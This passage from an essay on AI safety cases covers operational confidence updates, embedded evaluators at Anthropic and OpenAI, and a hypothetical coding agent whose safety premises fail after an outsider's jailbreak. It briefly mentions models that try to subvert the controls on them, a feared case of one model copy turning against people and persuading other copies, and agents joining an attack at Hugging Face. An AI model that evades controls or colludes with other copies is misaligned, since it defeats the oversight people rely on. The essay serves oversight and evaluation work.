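Operational data can also change how confident a developer should be. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an earlier approach that uses counts from operation to update the probabilities in a safety case by Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent causes a serious failure in one task in 100,000, and a 10% chance that the rate is one in 1,000. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the developer's confidence in the lower rate should rise to about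 96%. After 1,000 tasks with one failure, it should fall to about 20%.

One failure therefore matters far more than a long clean run, so failures need to be counted carefully. If the monitor misses half of them, the probability will rise because the missed failures are recorded as clean running. Updating the probability automatically also doesn't change the product, so when the probability falls to 20%, somebody still has to decide whether to withdraw the agent.

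### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps its safety argument up to date. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, on 15 October. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the material and publish their conclusions.

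Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internals of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, on terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.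 Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own reports, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Two reports, subject to redactions, using what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
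| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release. It can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. That committee has some power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and that the company had not pushed back. An evaluator's finding at OpenAI could therefore lead to protection if the committee acts on it.

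The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss the supervisors who work inside it, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Some METR employees also have social ties to people at AI companies that could disqualify an accountant from an audit.

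The point about authority is right, but the doubt about independence looks weaker after METR's first publications under the new access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

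Readers cannot check the finding, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers that material had been redacted. The public therefore has to take METR's conclusions on trust, though an informed outsider's word is better evidence than the company's own.

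OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think it falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limited access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

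OpenAI says it gives assessors access based on what each evaluation needs, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Limiting access is sensible security, particularly for model weights, but an evaluator that must specify in advance what it wants to see is less likely to find a problem nobody suspects. In July 2026, the relevant evidence was a message board on a package server, which few outsiders would have thought to ask for.

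### The four premises, each with an owner

The argument from a passed test had four premises, and each can stop being true after release. A hypothetical company sells a coding agent and claims that fewer than 1% of harmful cybersecurity requests get a usable answer. Before release, its testers sent 300 independent harmful requests to the complete product and received no usable answers, which supports an upper limit of 1% by the rule of three.

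| Premise | Evidence | Expires when | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passed the test | 300 transcripts, graded by people | A second grader finds a usable answer | The head of testing withdraws the result |
| The test predicts real use | Continuous red-teaming and a bug bounty | Somebody finds a method that works on most requests | The head of safeguards restricts access within two hours |
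| The company released what it tested | An automatic comparison of weights, prompt, filter and tools on every server | Any server differs | The engineer on duty takes that server offline |
| The product stays the same | The same comparison, repeated hourly, and a log of approved changes | Anybody changes a listed part | The product manager holds the change until testers have checked it |

On day 40, an outsider reports a jailbreak that works on nine out of ten requests. The original result still stands, every server matches the tested version, and nobody has changed anything. Only the premise about real use has failed, but the conclusion depends on all four premises. The head of safeguards therefore limits cybersecurity help to verified customers that afternoon, and engineers start retraining the filter.

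The new filter is also a change to the system, so the company has to test it before lifting the restriction. The testers rerun the 300 requests, along with new ones that use the reported method. The restriction protects people for the several days this testing takes.

The company also needs a plan for when the responsible person is asleep or disagrees. It could restrict access automatically if nobody responds within the two hours. For disagreements, safety engineers name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues note that this person may accept a risk if reducing it further would cost far more than the improvement is worth. Someone whose bonus depends on sales is the wrong person to make this decision.

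An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could do much to keep such a table accurate. It could check whether the hourly comparison actually ran and whether the head of safeguards met the two-hour limit the last time it applied.

### Does writing a safety case mislead its authors?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases would make AI researchers reason worse, because someone arguing that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he recommends that companies instead report the risks they find, as Anthropic now does. He also doubts that companies could make strong safety cases if AI advances quickly, or that they would slow down if they couldn't.

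Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had made a similar criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The Nimrod's safety case supports her argument, because the people who wrote it already thought the aircraft was safe.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint applies to badly made safety cases, since a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The method they describe does this. But the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that already knew these principles, so a developer's promise to follow them offers little reassurance.

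Joshua Clymer, lead author on the misuse example, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because writing them helps researchers think more clearly. Working on them led him to worry about a failure too rare to appear in tests, in which one copy of a model turns against people and then persuades the other copies to do the same. In the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined an attack after reading one another's messages, which makes his worry look well founded.

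Companies can also give the two jobs to different people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. But a decision not to replace safety cases with risk cases is weak evidence of whether reviewers would benefit from having both.

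A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to dispute, even if its author was biased. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case could dispute each premise because the company had written them down. But most safety cases will not get such a thorough review.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. AI developers are unusually well placed to test this. They could train deliberate flaws into several models, then give the same models to two sets of teams and ask one set for safety cases and the other for risk reports. They could then count how many flaws each set found.
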